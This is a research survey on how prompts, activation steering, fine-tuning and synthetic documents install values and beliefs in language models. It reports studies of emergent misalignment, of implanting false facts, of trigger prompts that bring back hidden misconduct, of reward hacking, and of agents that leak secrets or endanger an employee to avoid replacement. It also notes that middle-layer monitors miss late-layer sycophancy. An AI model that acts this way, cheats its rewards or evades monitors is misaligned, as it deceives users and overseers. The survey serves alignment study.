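*Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) compares a model's activations on the same reply with and without a prompt, subtracting one set from the other at each token. Ordinary steering adds the same vector at every token, so it would faithfully copy the prompt's effect only if these differences were all alike. When the prompt called for sycophancy, the differences in Llama-3.2-3B were large at some tokens and close to zero at others. A candour prompt might likewise change the activations a lot just after "That plan is" and hardly at all in the middle of "lottery tickets".

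Their replacement keeps a single direction $z$ per layer but lets its strength depend on the token's activations $h$:

$$h'=h+m\,\max(0,\,w\cdot h+c)\,z$$

Training sets $w$, $c$ and $z$ so that the steered activations match the prompted ones. The table gives average scores out of 100 for three traits (evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up). Steering was adjusted so that its replies were as coherent as the prompted ones.

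| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means, one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
| Token-dependent, one layer | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| Token-dependent, all layers | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |
| Prompt | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |

Steering at every layer matched or beat the prompt on character traits. It was less reliable for format instructions, which Gemma-2-9B followed 85.7% of the time when prompted and at most 71.9% when steered. For several kinds of format instruction, training barely reduced the mismatch in activations, which suggests that one direction per layer cannot reproduce what the prompt does.

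Bas and Novak found a similar division with ordinary steering. Steering scored 90.8 on personality traits, slightly above prompting's 87.9, but only 51.4 against prompting's 89.1 when the model had to imitate public figures such as Marie Curie. They conclude that steering can strengthen a disposition but is less effective at supplying knowledge. Steered replies also scored 44 out of 100 for relevance, compared with about 80 for prompted ones. That would be a serious defect in an adviser, whose warnings must identify the actual flaw in the plan. A better choice of layers and steering strengths might have reduced the damage.

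To measure how faithful the copies are, Heyman and Vandeputte divide the error by the size of the prompt's own effect:

$$\frac{\|\Delta_{\text{prompt}}-\Delta_{\text{steer}}\|}{\|\Delta_{\text{prompt}}\|}$$

An error of 0 means a method reproduces the prompted state exactly, and an error of 1 means it does no better than leaving the model alone. For sycophancy in Llama-3.2-3B, steering at all layers had a lower error from layer 10 onwards than a reworded prompt for the same trait. When the steering vector was added at only one layer, the error rose above 1 at that layer and fell below 1 at later layers. Two methods can therefore produce dissimilar states at one layer and more similar states later, so any claim that they converge has to specify a layer.

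This is the best evidence that steering can reproduce a prompt's internal effect. It is weaker evidence that prompts, training and steering naturally produce similar internal states, because the training optimized for that similarity.

### Broad misconduct by three routes

Emergent misalignment provides a test in which nobody was trying to make the internal states match. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 by fine-tuning a model to write insecure code. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) recounts that the model then also praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice, although the training data contained nothing like that.

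Nikita Afonin and others reported that examples in the context can have a similar effect. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) found that harmful answers in the context led to broad misconduct when the prompt presented them as behaviour to continue, rather than as evidence to consult. The effect varied with the content and the model. This fits the Bayesian account, since a document someone else wrote is poor evidence of how the assistant should behave.

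In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) gave the same 6,000 programming requests to a model and a version of it fine-tuned on insecure code. They averaged the difference in activations and added three times that average to the original model's activations. The table shows how often each version gave coherent, harmful answers to two sets of harmful requests. The original models did so at most 4.3% of the time.

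| Model | StrongREJECT, fine-tuned | StrongREJECT, steered | HEx-PHI, fine-tuned | HEx-PHI, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 11.5% | 18.2% | 21.7% | 27.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 13.4% | 19.8% | 26.3% | 39.7% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 19.8% | 23.3% | 28.7% | 35.3% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 21.7% | 57.5% | 32.7% | 62.0% |
| Gemma3-12B | 1.9% | 11.2% | 6.7% | 15.3% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 0.6% | 20.5% | 8.0% | 34.0% |

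In every case, steering with vectors derived from fine-tuning produced more harmful answers than the fine-tuning itself. The steered answers also contained less irrelevant material about code. Vectors derived from fine-tuning on secure code did not have a comparable effect, so steering in an arbitrary direction is not enough.

The higher rates depend on exaggerating the change. In a separate test on Qwen3.5-27B, a strength of 1, which adds the average difference at its actual size, produced harmful answers 0.3% of the time. A strength of 2.5 raised this to 37.4%, and at 5 the text was almost always incoherent. Unscaled fine-tuning gave 19.8%, so the new weights probably have an effect that the average difference doesn't capture, such as changing different tokens in different ways.

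The tests also measure something narrower than emergent misalignment. They consist of direct requests for harmful help, but Cao and colleagues note that emergently misaligned models can refuse such requests and misbehave elsewhere. Some of the effect may just be weakened refusal. The study did not test in-context examples, so its rates cannot be compared with the rates they produce.

### An honesty vector on a retrained model

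Cao and colleagues took their vector from the fine-tuned model, so some similarity between the two is to be expected. A vector obtained by one method would be stronger evidence if it also worked on a model altered by another. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) tested this for honesty in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*.

Researchers tested Llama-3.3-70B on 50 scenarios in which it had made a mistake, such as missing a security flaw in a code review, and the affected user asked about it. System prompts told the model either to be truthful or to be evasive. The researchers trained a linear classifier to separate the activations of the two kinds of reply and used the direction it found as the honesty vector. During steering, they changed only the token activations on the dishonest side of the classifier's boundary. One method moved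 these activations to a fixed point on the honest side, and another reflected them across the boundary.

They then applied the vector to a copy of the model that had become misaligned through fine-tuning on risky financial advice. On MASK, an honesty benchmark, the original model scored 56.3% and the misaligned copy 46.2%. Steering raised the copy's score to 79.4% with the first method and 74.6% with the second.

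The strongest support here for a shared representation is that the vector came from prompts but worked on a change in weights. Herbster and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning left the honesty direction largely unchanged. They also cite Anna Soligo and others, who found that fine-tuning on different harmful datasets led to similar directions for misalignment.

The result does not establish that steering repaired the fine-tuned copy. Both scores are far above the original model's scores without steering, and steering the original model gave almost the same scores, 81.2% and 75.5%. The vector seems to push any version of the model to a similar level of honesty, whether or not fine-tuning disturbed the direction it pushes along. A strong push along an intact direction could make up for damage elsewhere. MASK measures only honesty, so the scores do not show whether the copy stopped giving reckless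 financial advice.

In Llama, the classifier also often placed ordinary text with no bearing on honesty near the boundary or on the dishonest side. The first method altered that text anyway and lowered the model's general ability. A developer who used the boundary to detect dishonesty would get many false alarms.

### A change that the middle layers cannot reveal

If all routes met at one layer, the layers where steering works best should explain how far a trained behaviour spreads. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, tested this by fine-tuning five models on unsafe advice about one subject and measuring unsafe advice about others. When they trained only three consecutive layers, the behaviour spread to other subjects more readily from the first three layers than from the last three, and the spread generally declined with depth in between. Steering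 worked best in the middle of the network and showed no such trend.

A shared state in the middle layers could explain part of this, because changes to later layers would come too late to affect it. But it does not explain the results for sycophancy, the trait most directly opposed to candour. When researchers fine-tuned models on sycophantic answers about law or medicine, the sycophancy spread almost completely to other subjects, and it generally made no difference whether they trained the first three layers or the last three.

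This rules out the convergence hypothesis as a general claim, although different methods may still share directions in particular models, and the honesty vector is some evidence that they do. When training changes only the last three layers, every earlier layer produces the same activations as before on the same text. A candid chatbot and its sycophantic copy would therefore have identical middle-layer activations while processing the lottery player's message. A monitor on those layers could not detect a difference until the copy's flattery was part of the context.

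## How well a value holds when installed by different routes

Two chatbots may give the lottery player the same warning, but one of them may take it back as soon as he objects. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, developed a way to measure this kind of difference for facts. They define belief depth as how closely an implanted fact behaves like one the model learned in pretraining, and they judge it by three properties:

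- Generality: the model uses the fact in tasks that relate to it only indirectly.
- Robustness: the model keeps to the fact when it examines its own beliefs or when someone argues against it.
- Internal representation: the fact produces activations like those of true statements.

By the same standard, a chatbot's candour would be deep if the chatbot also pointed out flaws in climbing routes, kept doing so when users pleaded for encouragement, and represented the rule internally in much the same way as behaviour learned in ordinary training.

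### Twenty-four false facts in one model

Slocum and colleagues implanted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time. Some concerned events after the model's training data ended, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join BRICS. Others misreported earlier events or got a technical detail subtly wrong. The most egregious contradicted basic knowledge, for example by stating that gravity follows an inverse cube law. The researchers compared three routes:

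- For the prompt, Claude wrote 20 persuasive system prompts per fact, and the researchers kept the most effective one.
- For the model edit, they described a world in which the fact is true, split the description into single-sentence claims, and wrote each claim into the weights with AlphaEdit.
- For synthetic document fine-tuning, they trained the model on 40,000 generated documents that treat the fact as true, about 20 million tokens in all, mixed with as many ordinary web pages.

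One of the false facts was that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. The researchers tested how broadly models applied it by asking for code for a smart oven, safety procedures for a commercial bakery, and an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget. Models given a fact through a prompt or documents usually applied it in such tasks, though less reliably when the fact was egregious. Edited models mostly did not apply it.

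AlphaEdit links a subject to an object, as in "The capital of France is Rome", but the facts in this test were whole stories. A short claim such as "The amendment passed by 52%-48%" doesn't identify the amendment, so the model cannot connect it with the other claims. A longer claim identifies the amendment, but the extra words change the activations that AlphaEdit uses as the key. Adding more rewordings of each claim did not consistently help.

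Prompted models often abandoned the implanted fact when challenged, while document-trained models mostly kept it unless it was egregiously false. The researchers told each model that its training had included something false and asked it to answer from first principles, asked it to criticize a text that contained the fact, and had another model argue against the fact for four turns. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems but identified it as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it.

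Longer reasoning made little difference. A document-trained Qwen3-32B changed its position partway through its reasoning in at most 10% of cases. Detailed contrary evidence from a simulated web search weakened the implanted beliefs considerably, but similar evidence for a falsehood also swayed the original model. A belief that survives an argument may therefore still give way to a convincing document in the context.

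A linear classifier trained on the model's activations for ordinary true and false statements usually classified the implanted facts as true and the facts they replaced as false, whether prompts or documents had implanted them. Facts can therefore have similar internal representations but differ in robustness.

They also ran a stricter test on Llama 3.1 8B. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts and trained classifiers to find any direction that separated true from false, then tested each classifier on a subject left out of its training. The classifiers caught most of the false facts, but with document training they missed all those about events after the model's training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. Detecting a false fact does not prove that the model disbelieves it, because the synthetic documents also contained unusually many words that express surprise, which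 the classifiers may have picked up on.

### Combining facts in context and after training

When Slocum and colleagues trained the model on paraphrases of a single description instead of varied documents, it still answered direct questions well but used the fact less in indirect tasks. This fits experiments comparing what models infer from text in their context with what they infer after fine-tuning on the same text.

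*On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods on facts that could not have been in pretraining. In one dataset, each fictional celebrity's name came before a description, such as the title of a film she had directed. The test gave the description and asked for the name. Gemini 1.5 Flash had almost zero accuracy after fine-tuning on the dataset and almost perfect accuracy with the dataset in its context. The fine-tuned model preferred names that had appeared as answers in training, whatever the question was.

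The model also solved syllogisms with invented words much more reliably when the statements were in its context than when it had been fine-tuned on them. For example, given "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon", it should conclude that all troff are yomp. The advantage of context was smaller in a large, connected set of facts about 110 categories, where fine-tuning alone produced some correct reversals. When training gave only one fact about a category, context helped very little.

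The researchers then gave a model the training data in its context, had it write out reversals and other inferences, and added these to the fine-tuning data. With these additions, fine-tuning matched in-context learning and sometimes did better. The procedure resembles context distillation.

Suppose a developer wants a chatbot to be candid, and its guidelines say in one place that medical decisions count as plans and in another that the chatbot must point out flaws in plans. A model with both sentences in its context can probably combine them when a user describes a risky diet. A model that learned them separately in training may not, unless the training also included examples that connect them.

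Fine-tuning sometimes generalizes better than in-context learning. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, gave 18 models the same examples from artificial languages, either in context or as training data. They then tested whether the models assigned higher probability to grammatical strings than to similar ungrammatical ones. Fine-tuning did better on new strings from the same language, and the two methods did equally well on strings from other languages.

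Ghosh and colleagues also compared the probabilities that the two methods gave to individual strings. These correlated well when both methods had only partly learned the language, but diverged as both became more proficient. The task involved only syntax, so the result is not direct evidence about conduct.

### Training a model to take its prompt seriously

How weak prompts are under challenge depends partly on how the weights respond to them. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on documents about many false facts. Before each document, they placed a system prompt that stated the document's false fact inside a special tag. They then put a new fact in the tag and used the model as an ordinary chatbot.

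An answer counted as a success only if the model acted on the fact without citing the prompt as its source. The original model did this 9% of the time on simple questions. Training on 100 facts raised the rate to 65%, and training on 10,000 facts raised it to 86%. But when users pushed back, the model held to the new fact less often than models trained on documents about that fact.

Reinforcement learning that penalized any mention of the tag made the model more resistant to push-back, though still less resistant than those models. Sutradhar and Roger note that such training could teach a model to hide where a claim came from without making it believe the claim more.

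A developer could try something similar with rules of conduct by training one model to treat any value an operator puts in the prompt as its own. Deleting the prompt would still remove the value, but how firmly the model held it would depend largely on the weights.

### Why facts may be a poor guide to values

Slocum and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test normative beliefs, and there is reason to expect values to behave differently. A false fact conflicts with other things the model knows. On most of their tests, the probability the original model assigned to a false fact explained about 60% of the variation in how well documents implanted it. The instruction "tell users plainly when their plan has a flaw" is not false, so nothing the model knows contradicts it.

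Instructed values and factual beliefs also face different challenges. Someone who disputes a baking temperature offers evidence, whereas a user who pleads for encouragement only asks for something the rule forbids, so the outcome depends on how the model ranks the developer's instruction against the user's wishes. A prompt for candour might hold much better than a prompt about cakes, or it might fail for other reasons. Tests of factual belief also mostly don't measure the gap between knowing a value and acting on it.

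*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) suggests that whether a belief holds across contexts probably depends more on its content than on how the model acquired it. If the same is true of values, an experiment that ranks the routes by how well one value holds may not predict their ranking for another value.

### The same training examples, different values

Experiments on values show that training on examples of good conduct does not always determine which value a model learns. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) added a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning in which a model trains on synthetic documents about its model spec, which explains how it should behave and why.

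In the simplest experiment, researchers wrote two specs that explained the same cheese preferences differently. In one, the model likes cream cheese better than Brie because it values affordable things, and in the other, because it values American things. They trained a separate copy of Llama 3.1 8B on documents about each spec, then fine-tuned both copies on identical conversations about cheese. The first copy then preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, and the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Copies trained only on the documents showed these values less strongly.

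A developer who tested these models only on cheese would find them alike. Examples of candour are ambiguous in the same way. A chatbot that learns to warn people about lottery tickets and risky shares could be learning to be candid or to discourage risk, and the difference would appear when a user's plan is too cautious.

The researchers also tested the method on misconduct by AI agents. The model managed a company's email, discovered that it might be replaced, and could leak secrets or endanger an employee to prevent this. The fine-tuning conversations were much simpler, each with a single question and answer. Training on the documents and then on these conversations reduced the misconduct rate from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B. Neither stage alone reduced it nearly as much.

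They compared this with a version of the supervised stage of deliberative alignment, an OpenAI method that trains models to reason about their safety rules before they answer. They left out the reinforcement learning that follows in the full method. Misconduct fell to 48% in Qwen2.5-32B and 14% in Qwen3-32B.

The advantage may not last in large-scale training. Li, Wichers and colleagues kept the documents fixed at 41 million tokens and varied the number of fine-tuning examples from 1,250 to 80,000. Models that had trained on the documents needed between a tenth and a sixtieth as many examples to do as well as models that had not. But when Qwen3-32B trained on the largest sets of examples with written reasoning, misconduct was close to zero with or without the documents, so the test was too easy to show whether the documents still helped.

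Explaining the rules made the model less likely to misuse them. When the spec contained only five bare rules, Qwen2.5-32B misused its own safety policies to justify a harmful act in 20% of cases. Adding the reasons for each rule reduced this to 2%, while a spec of the same length that instead added more detailed rules reduced it to 12%. This agrees with Kutasov and colleagues' finding that examples of good reasoning teach more than examples of good actions alone.

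OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) gives another reason for caution. The researchers trained one copy of a model similar to o4-mini on 230,000 documents about AIs that behave well, and another copy on the same number of documents about AIs that behave badly. Both copies then had extensive reasoning training. On multiple-choice questions that resembled the documents, they differed in the expected direction. On more realistic conversations the differences were inconsistent, and the copy trained on documents about bad behaviour did better on one benchmark. On agent tasks the two were about equal overall.

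This shows that the effect of documents can fade by the end of training. It does not refute the results on model specs, because OpenAI's documents were stories and articles about AIs' choices that were not based on a spec, and they were not followed by examples of the desired conduct. OpenAI had more success with a later stage of training. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) found in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* that rewarding beneficial traits in realistic scenarios improved conduct beyond the subjects used in training, and that the improvement persisted under adversarial pressure.

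### Asking for a trait so that the model does not keep it

Training data may teach a useful skill along with an unwanted trait, as when expert financial advice also flatters the customer. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, propose fine-tuning on such data with a system prompt that requests the unwanted trait, for example "You flatter users". When the developer removes this prompt at deployment, the trait mostly does not appear.

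The demonstration used maths answers written in Spanish and entirely in capital letters. Ordinary fine-tuning taught models both habits. When Qwen2.5-7B was trained with "You always respond in Spanish" in its prompt, it later answered in English capitals 75% of the time under one neutral prompt and 35% under another, although the training data contained no English answers. When the training prompt asked for capitals instead, the model later answered in Spanish with normal capitalisation at least 96% of the time.

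Tan and colleagues suggest that the prompt makes the trait less surprising and so leaves training with less to change. To see how this could work, we can treat the choice of Spanish as a single decision with log odds $z$ and probability $p=1/(1+e^{-z})$. Training raises $\ln p$, and the strength of its push on $z$ is

$$\frac{d\ln p}{dz}=1-p$$

If the model would choose Spanish 1% of the time without the prompt, training pushes it towards Spanish with a strength of 0.99. If the prompt raises that rate to 95%, the strength falls to 0.05, about a twentieth as much. The model still gives the capitals a low probability, so training continues to push it towards them.

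An experiment with invented associations supports this explanation. Researchers first trained a model to speak German when its prompt was "You are Alice" and Spanish when it was "You are Bob". They then trained it on German answers with the Alice prompt, and it still spoke Spanish as Bob. When the model had not already learned to speak German as Alice, the same training made it speak German as Bob too. In a similar test with capital letters, the Alice prompt had a much weaker effect.

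The method also reduces emergent misalignment. When GPT-4.1 was trained on insecure code with "You are a malicious, evil assistant" in its prompt, it learned to write insecure code but rarely misbehaved in other ways.

However, the prompt "You are evil" easily brought the misconduct back, and even "You write secure code" did so to some extent. Other researchers had prevented emergent misalignment by having users in the training data explain that they needed insecure code for teaching. When Tan and colleagues gave such a model the prompt "I'm teaching a class on cybersecurity", it sometimes became broadly misaligned. The original model did not misbehave under that prompt, so following instructions cannot explain the result.

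Training had therefore changed the weights so that the model misbehaved only in certain contexts. The misconduct would not appear if the trained model were given a neutral prompt, or if the original model were given the triggering prompt. A developer who tests a model only under its usual system prompt could easily miss such a trait.

Good traits can become conditional in the same way. Suppose a developer trains a chatbot on candid replies and includes an instruction to be candid in every training prompt. The instruction already makes those replies likely, so training may do little to make the chatbot candid without it. Context distillation avoids this by leaving the instruction out during training.

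Slocum and colleagues found something similar with facts. Labelling every training document as false weakened only the model's egregiously false beliefs. But when they trained the model on conversations with a system prompt that told it to pretend the facts were true, it did not believe them once the prompt was removed.

### A belief that later training ignored

The tests of belief depth don't measure how an implanted belief influences later training. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) examined this with reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task. Models that learn to reward hack in reinforcement learning can become broadly misaligned, and earlier work had found that an inoculation prompt calling the behaviour acceptable prevents this misalignment. Jose and Stastny tested whether using documents to implant the same belief before reinforcement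 learning would also prevent it.

Researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents (200 million tokens) that presented reward hacking as a way to help developers find flaws. The belief was deep by the usual tests, since the model applied it in related tasks, defended it in debate and approved more of its own cheating. They then gave the model 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, which it could pass only by cheating, for example by ending the program before the tests ran.

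The documents did not protect the model. The four document-trained runs that learned to cheat had combined misalignment scores between 0.37 and 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for runs that learned to cheat without the documents or an inoculation prompt. Models trained with an inoculation prompt instead scored about the same as models that had never learned to cheat. The same idea therefore protected the model when it was in the context during training, but not when documents had put it into the weights beforehand.

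Documents can influence later training in other cases. In a second experiment, about 19,000 documents described reward hackers as consequentialists, who judge actions by their results. After the same reinforcement learning, the model trained on these documents gave consequentialist reasons much more often, whereas reward hacking had no such effect on a model without them. Jose and Stastny conclude that documents can create a new association but do not easily override an existing one, such as the link between cheating and bad character. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) similarly warns that tendencies acquired early may be hard to overwrite because pretraining makes up most of a model's training.

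The experiments used one model and one set of problems, and they do not establish that the age of the association made the difference. More documents or full fine-tuning might have worked better. Still, a chatbot that argues convincingly for candour may not stay candid through further training. If pretraining has linked pleasing people with flattery, later training on customers' ratings might still bring out the flattery.

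### One persona, two safety records

Steering and prompting can also produce the same persona in ordinary conversation but very different replies to dangerous requests. In *Persona Non Grata*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) used both methods to give four models 25 personas, each built from standard personality traits. They tested the models with about 380 prompts from safety benchmarks, on subjects from medicine to violence. The table shows the average percentage of unsafe replies.

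| Model | System prompt | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.3 | 61.8 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 31.6 | 10.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 25.2 | 9.4 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 28.9 | 3.5 |

Neither route is safer in general. Steering was much more dangerous in Llama, and prompting was more dangerous in the other three.

The most striking case was a highly conscientious and agreeable persona in Llama, produced once by prompting and once by steering. The researchers adjusted the steering until both versions expressed the persona equally strongly in harmless conversations. The prompted version then gave unsafe replies 3.8% of the time, and the steered version 81.8%. For another persona, matched in the same way, the steered version was safer, giving unsafe replies 29.5% of the time against 41.4% for the prompted version.

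Excessive steering does not explain the reversal. At a quarter of the usual strength, steering produced fewer unsafe replies than prompting on average, but the personas' order from safest to most dangerous was still nearly the reverse of their order under prompting. The conscientious persona's unsafe replies at the usual strength were also coherent and on topic.

Li, Yang and colleagues trace part of the effect to directions in Llama's residual stream. The direction for conscientiousness points partly away from the one that produces refusals, so adding it makes refusal less likely, even though the word "conscientious" suggests the opposite. A system prompt instead acts through the meaning of its words. The directions explain the effect less well for combinations of traits and for other models.

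A steering vector for candour could have a similar side effect, since frankness and refusal may also lie in opposite directions inside a model. Tests of the prompted version would not reveal this. Personas that were dangerous when prompted in one model tended to be so in the others, with rank correlations between 0.71 and 0.96, but these rankings did not predict which personas were dangerous under steering. A developer who replaces a candour prompt with a steering vector would therefore have to repeat the safety tests, even if users notice no difference in the advice.

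## Whether the values belong to the weights, the persona or the whole system

Steering and prompting gave Llama the same conscientious persona, but the two versions had opposite safety records. Whether they shared a value depends on whether values belong to the weights, the character the model enacts, or the whole system of weights, context and surrounding software.

Some philosophers would reject all three answers. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that language models cannot plausibly have the intentions that would give their words literal meaning, and having a value seems to require at least as much. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, avoids this dispute by speaking of quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. A system has a quasi-desire if an observer can interpret it as behaving like something with that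 desire, whether or not it really has one. Chalmers admits that such states are easy to have, as Congdon (2025) reports in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*. Even a robot vacuum cleaner with a map has a quasi-desire to cross the flat. Readers who doubt that a chatbot can have values can take "value" in this weaker sense and still ask whether the values belong to the weights, the persona or the whole system.

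### The weights answer

The case for the weights starts from the fact that a prompt depends on earlier training:

1. The sentence "tell users plainly when their plan has a flaw" does little in a base model.
2. Training produces the tendency to act on such sentences.
3. A system prompt therefore only directs a tendency that is already in the weights.
4. So any value the chatbot acts on belongs to the weights.

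There is good evidence that the same prompt can have very different effects on different models. *The Librarian Who Refused to Code* (2026) reports an experiment that gave two models a librarian persona and then asked them to write code. Anthropic's Opus withheld the code in a fifth of cases and added disclaimers in most, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 effectively ignored the persona. The paper interprets a persona as a soft instruction that competes with a model's default helpfulness. The experiment recorded only behaviour, so it does not show how either model resolved the conflict.

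The main objection is that the fourth step does not follow. Suppose we run one set of weights with two system prompts, one asking for candour and the other for constant encouragement. We get a candid chatbot and a flattering one, and the weights cannot explain the difference because they are the same in both.

The weights contain a conditional tendency to be candid when told to be candid and encouraging when told to encourage. Someone defending the view that values belong to the weights can cite this tendency, but it makes compliance the value in the weights, not candour.

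The view that values belong to the weights better explains preferences that no prompt supplies. Anthropic gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the start of a user's message that used a coin toss to choose between two tasks. Heads meant calculating a dice probability, and tails meant writing a program to poison a city's water supply. The message stopped just before the result. Claude continued it with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 such messages, the base model usually gave the two results about equal probability. Claude was continuing the user's message rather than replying as an assistant, so its preferences affected text outside the role that training had targeted.

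*On the functional self of LLMs* proposes looking for persistent values, which may differ from those of the trained assistant. One test it suggests is to measure how much fine-tuning it takes to remove a trait, on the assumption that the traits hardest to remove are the most central.

*Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) summarizes a different objection, from Chalmers, to identifying the model with whatever we talk to. He argues that a model is an abstract function, that it does not change during a conversation, and that it behaves very differently in different contexts. The first two points matter less for values than for conversation partners, because values can be dispositions, and a thing can have a disposition without exercising it, as a sugar cube is soluble even in a dry jar. The third point repeats the earlier objection about the two prompts.

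### The persona answer

In 2026 Sam Marks, Jack Lindsey and Chris Olah of Anthropic set out the persona selection model, which treats an AI assistant as a character that a language model has learned to write. It supports the following argument:

1. Predicting text teaches a model to write as many different characters, both real and fictional.
2. Later training makes some versions of one character, the Assistant, more probable. Each training example counts as evidence for the versions that would have replied in that way.
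3. The context shifts these probabilities further.
4. The resulting character's traits predict the chatbot's behaviour, including in situations unlike those in training.
5. So the values belong to the character.

Some striking evidence supports the fourth step. After researchers trained a model to use archaic names for birds, it also stated that the United States had 38 states. The bird names and the state count have little in common except that a nineteenth-century writer might use both.

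*R$^2$A* (2026) separates the choice of a character from its performance. With a handful of possible characters $z$, the probability of a reply $y$ in context $x$ under persona instructions $p$ is

$$P(y\mid x,p)=\sum_z q(z\mid x,p)\,P(y\mid x,z)$$

The first factor is persona selection and the second is persona realization. They need not correspond to separate parts of the network.

Suppose there are only two characters, a candid adviser who warns the lottery player 95% of the time and a flatterer who does so 10% of the time. With invented selection probabilities, four versions of the chatbot would behave as follows:

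| Version | Probability of the candid character | Probability of a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Original weights, no prompt | 30% | 35.5% |
| Original weights, prompt for candour | 90% | 86.5% |
| Original weights, prompt for flattery | 10% | 18.5% |
| Distilled weights, no prompt | 90% | 86.5% |

The prompted and distilled versions give the warning equally often because both make the candid character probable. The formula also distinguishes two reasons why different weights might do worse with the same prompt. They might select the candid character less often, or they might select it just as often but miss the flaw more often. If their candid character warned only 60% of the time, the overall rate would fall to 55% even though the selection probability had not changed.

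#### From a mask to a neutral simulator

Anthropic leaves open how much of a chatbot's behaviour the persona explains. At one extreme is the "masked shoggoth" view, named after a fictional monster, in which the model is an alien agent that plays the Assistant for its own purposes. The chatbot's candour would then be a performance that the agent could drop. At the other extreme, the model is like an operating system that runs the character as a program and has no goals, so all the values belong to the character.

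A router, a simple mechanism that switches characters, is an intermediate possibility. A model trained to keep users engaged might learn to switch to a livelier character when it estimates that a user is getting bored. None of the characters would have engagement as a goal, but the switching would still promote it. A router could also replace a candid adviser with an encouraging one whenever a user became annoyed. A developer who examined only the candid adviser would find nothing wrong with it. In other possibilities, a second character is behind the Assistant, such as an actor playing the part or the author of a story in which the Assistant later turns bad.

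When Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, the model treated the request as part of a programming notebook and continued the file. This is evidence against a strong version of the shoggoth view, because no agent with its own goals appeared when the Assistant was absent. The coin-toss result counts against a perfectly neutral simulator, although the Assistant's traits may just show up in other text. Anthropic does not think these observations do much to settle the question.

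#### Critics of the persona answer

*Fictionalism about Personas* argues that personas are fictional characters the model generates, and denies that the model has the persona's mental states or even simulates them. If this is right, the adviser is candid in the way Sherlock Holmes is observant. The description can help us predict the text, but it is not literally true of anything in the computer.

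*Role playing vs self modelling* objects to treating the Assistant as one role among many. A model playing John F. Kennedy cannot phone his wife, and it knows every common programming language, which does not fit the role. A model playing an AI assistant has the users and coding tools it would expect. Training in which the model acts and sees the results should therefore favour the more accurate self-description. This seems right, but it has little bearing on candour, because flattering assistants also have users and coding tools, and the essay accepts that developers can choose many traits freely.

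Congdon raises the most serious objection. He argues that if one prompt can reverse a chatbot's supposed beliefs and desires, they are predictions about what fits the context and not psychological states.

Beckmann and Butlin's distinction between personas and shallower roles offers a reply. A persona is a stable profile of values and traits to which a model can return in different conversations. They cite experiments in which an assistant playing Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, still refused harmful requests, whereas a model drawn more deeply into the character did not. A one-line prompt for flattery might likewise give the assistant a flattering role while leaving it candid when the stakes are high.

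This reply depends on there being distinct personas rather than a continuous range of characters. Christina Lu and others recorded the activations of three models as they played 275 roles. Four directions accounted for 70% of the variation between roles in Gemma 2 27B, compared with 19 in Llama 3.3 70B. The main direction separated assistant-like roles, such as teacher and librarian, from roles such as ghost and demon. Beckmann and Butlin call the evidence promising but limited. A small number of directions does not imply clear boundaries between personas, because characters could still vary continuously along those directions.

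They also tested how a persona lasts through a conversation. In a long exchange, Qwen3-32B had come to describe itself as a conscious being. They edited the stored attention keys and values from its earlier replies, moving them towards the assistant persona without changing the text. They then asked the model ten times who it was. The unedited version called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time, while the edited version always called itself a language model. The experiment was small, but it shows that the character a model enacts can depend on activations from earlier in the conversation, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a persona belongs to the weights alone.

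### The whole-system answer

Gilbert Ryle and later philosophers have explained mental states as dispositions, which are tendencies to behave in certain ways under certain conditions. Eric Schwitzgebel, for instance, holds that to believe something is to match a typical profile of dispositions closely enough, so that a person can partly believe it. Applied to values, this approach gives a third argument:

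1. To have a value is to be disposed to act, judge and give reasons in characteristic ways across many situations.
2. In the prompted chatbot, neither the weights nor the prompt has the dispositions of a candid adviser without the other.
3. Together they do, along with any software that steers the model or checks its replies.
4. So the value belongs to the whole arrangement.

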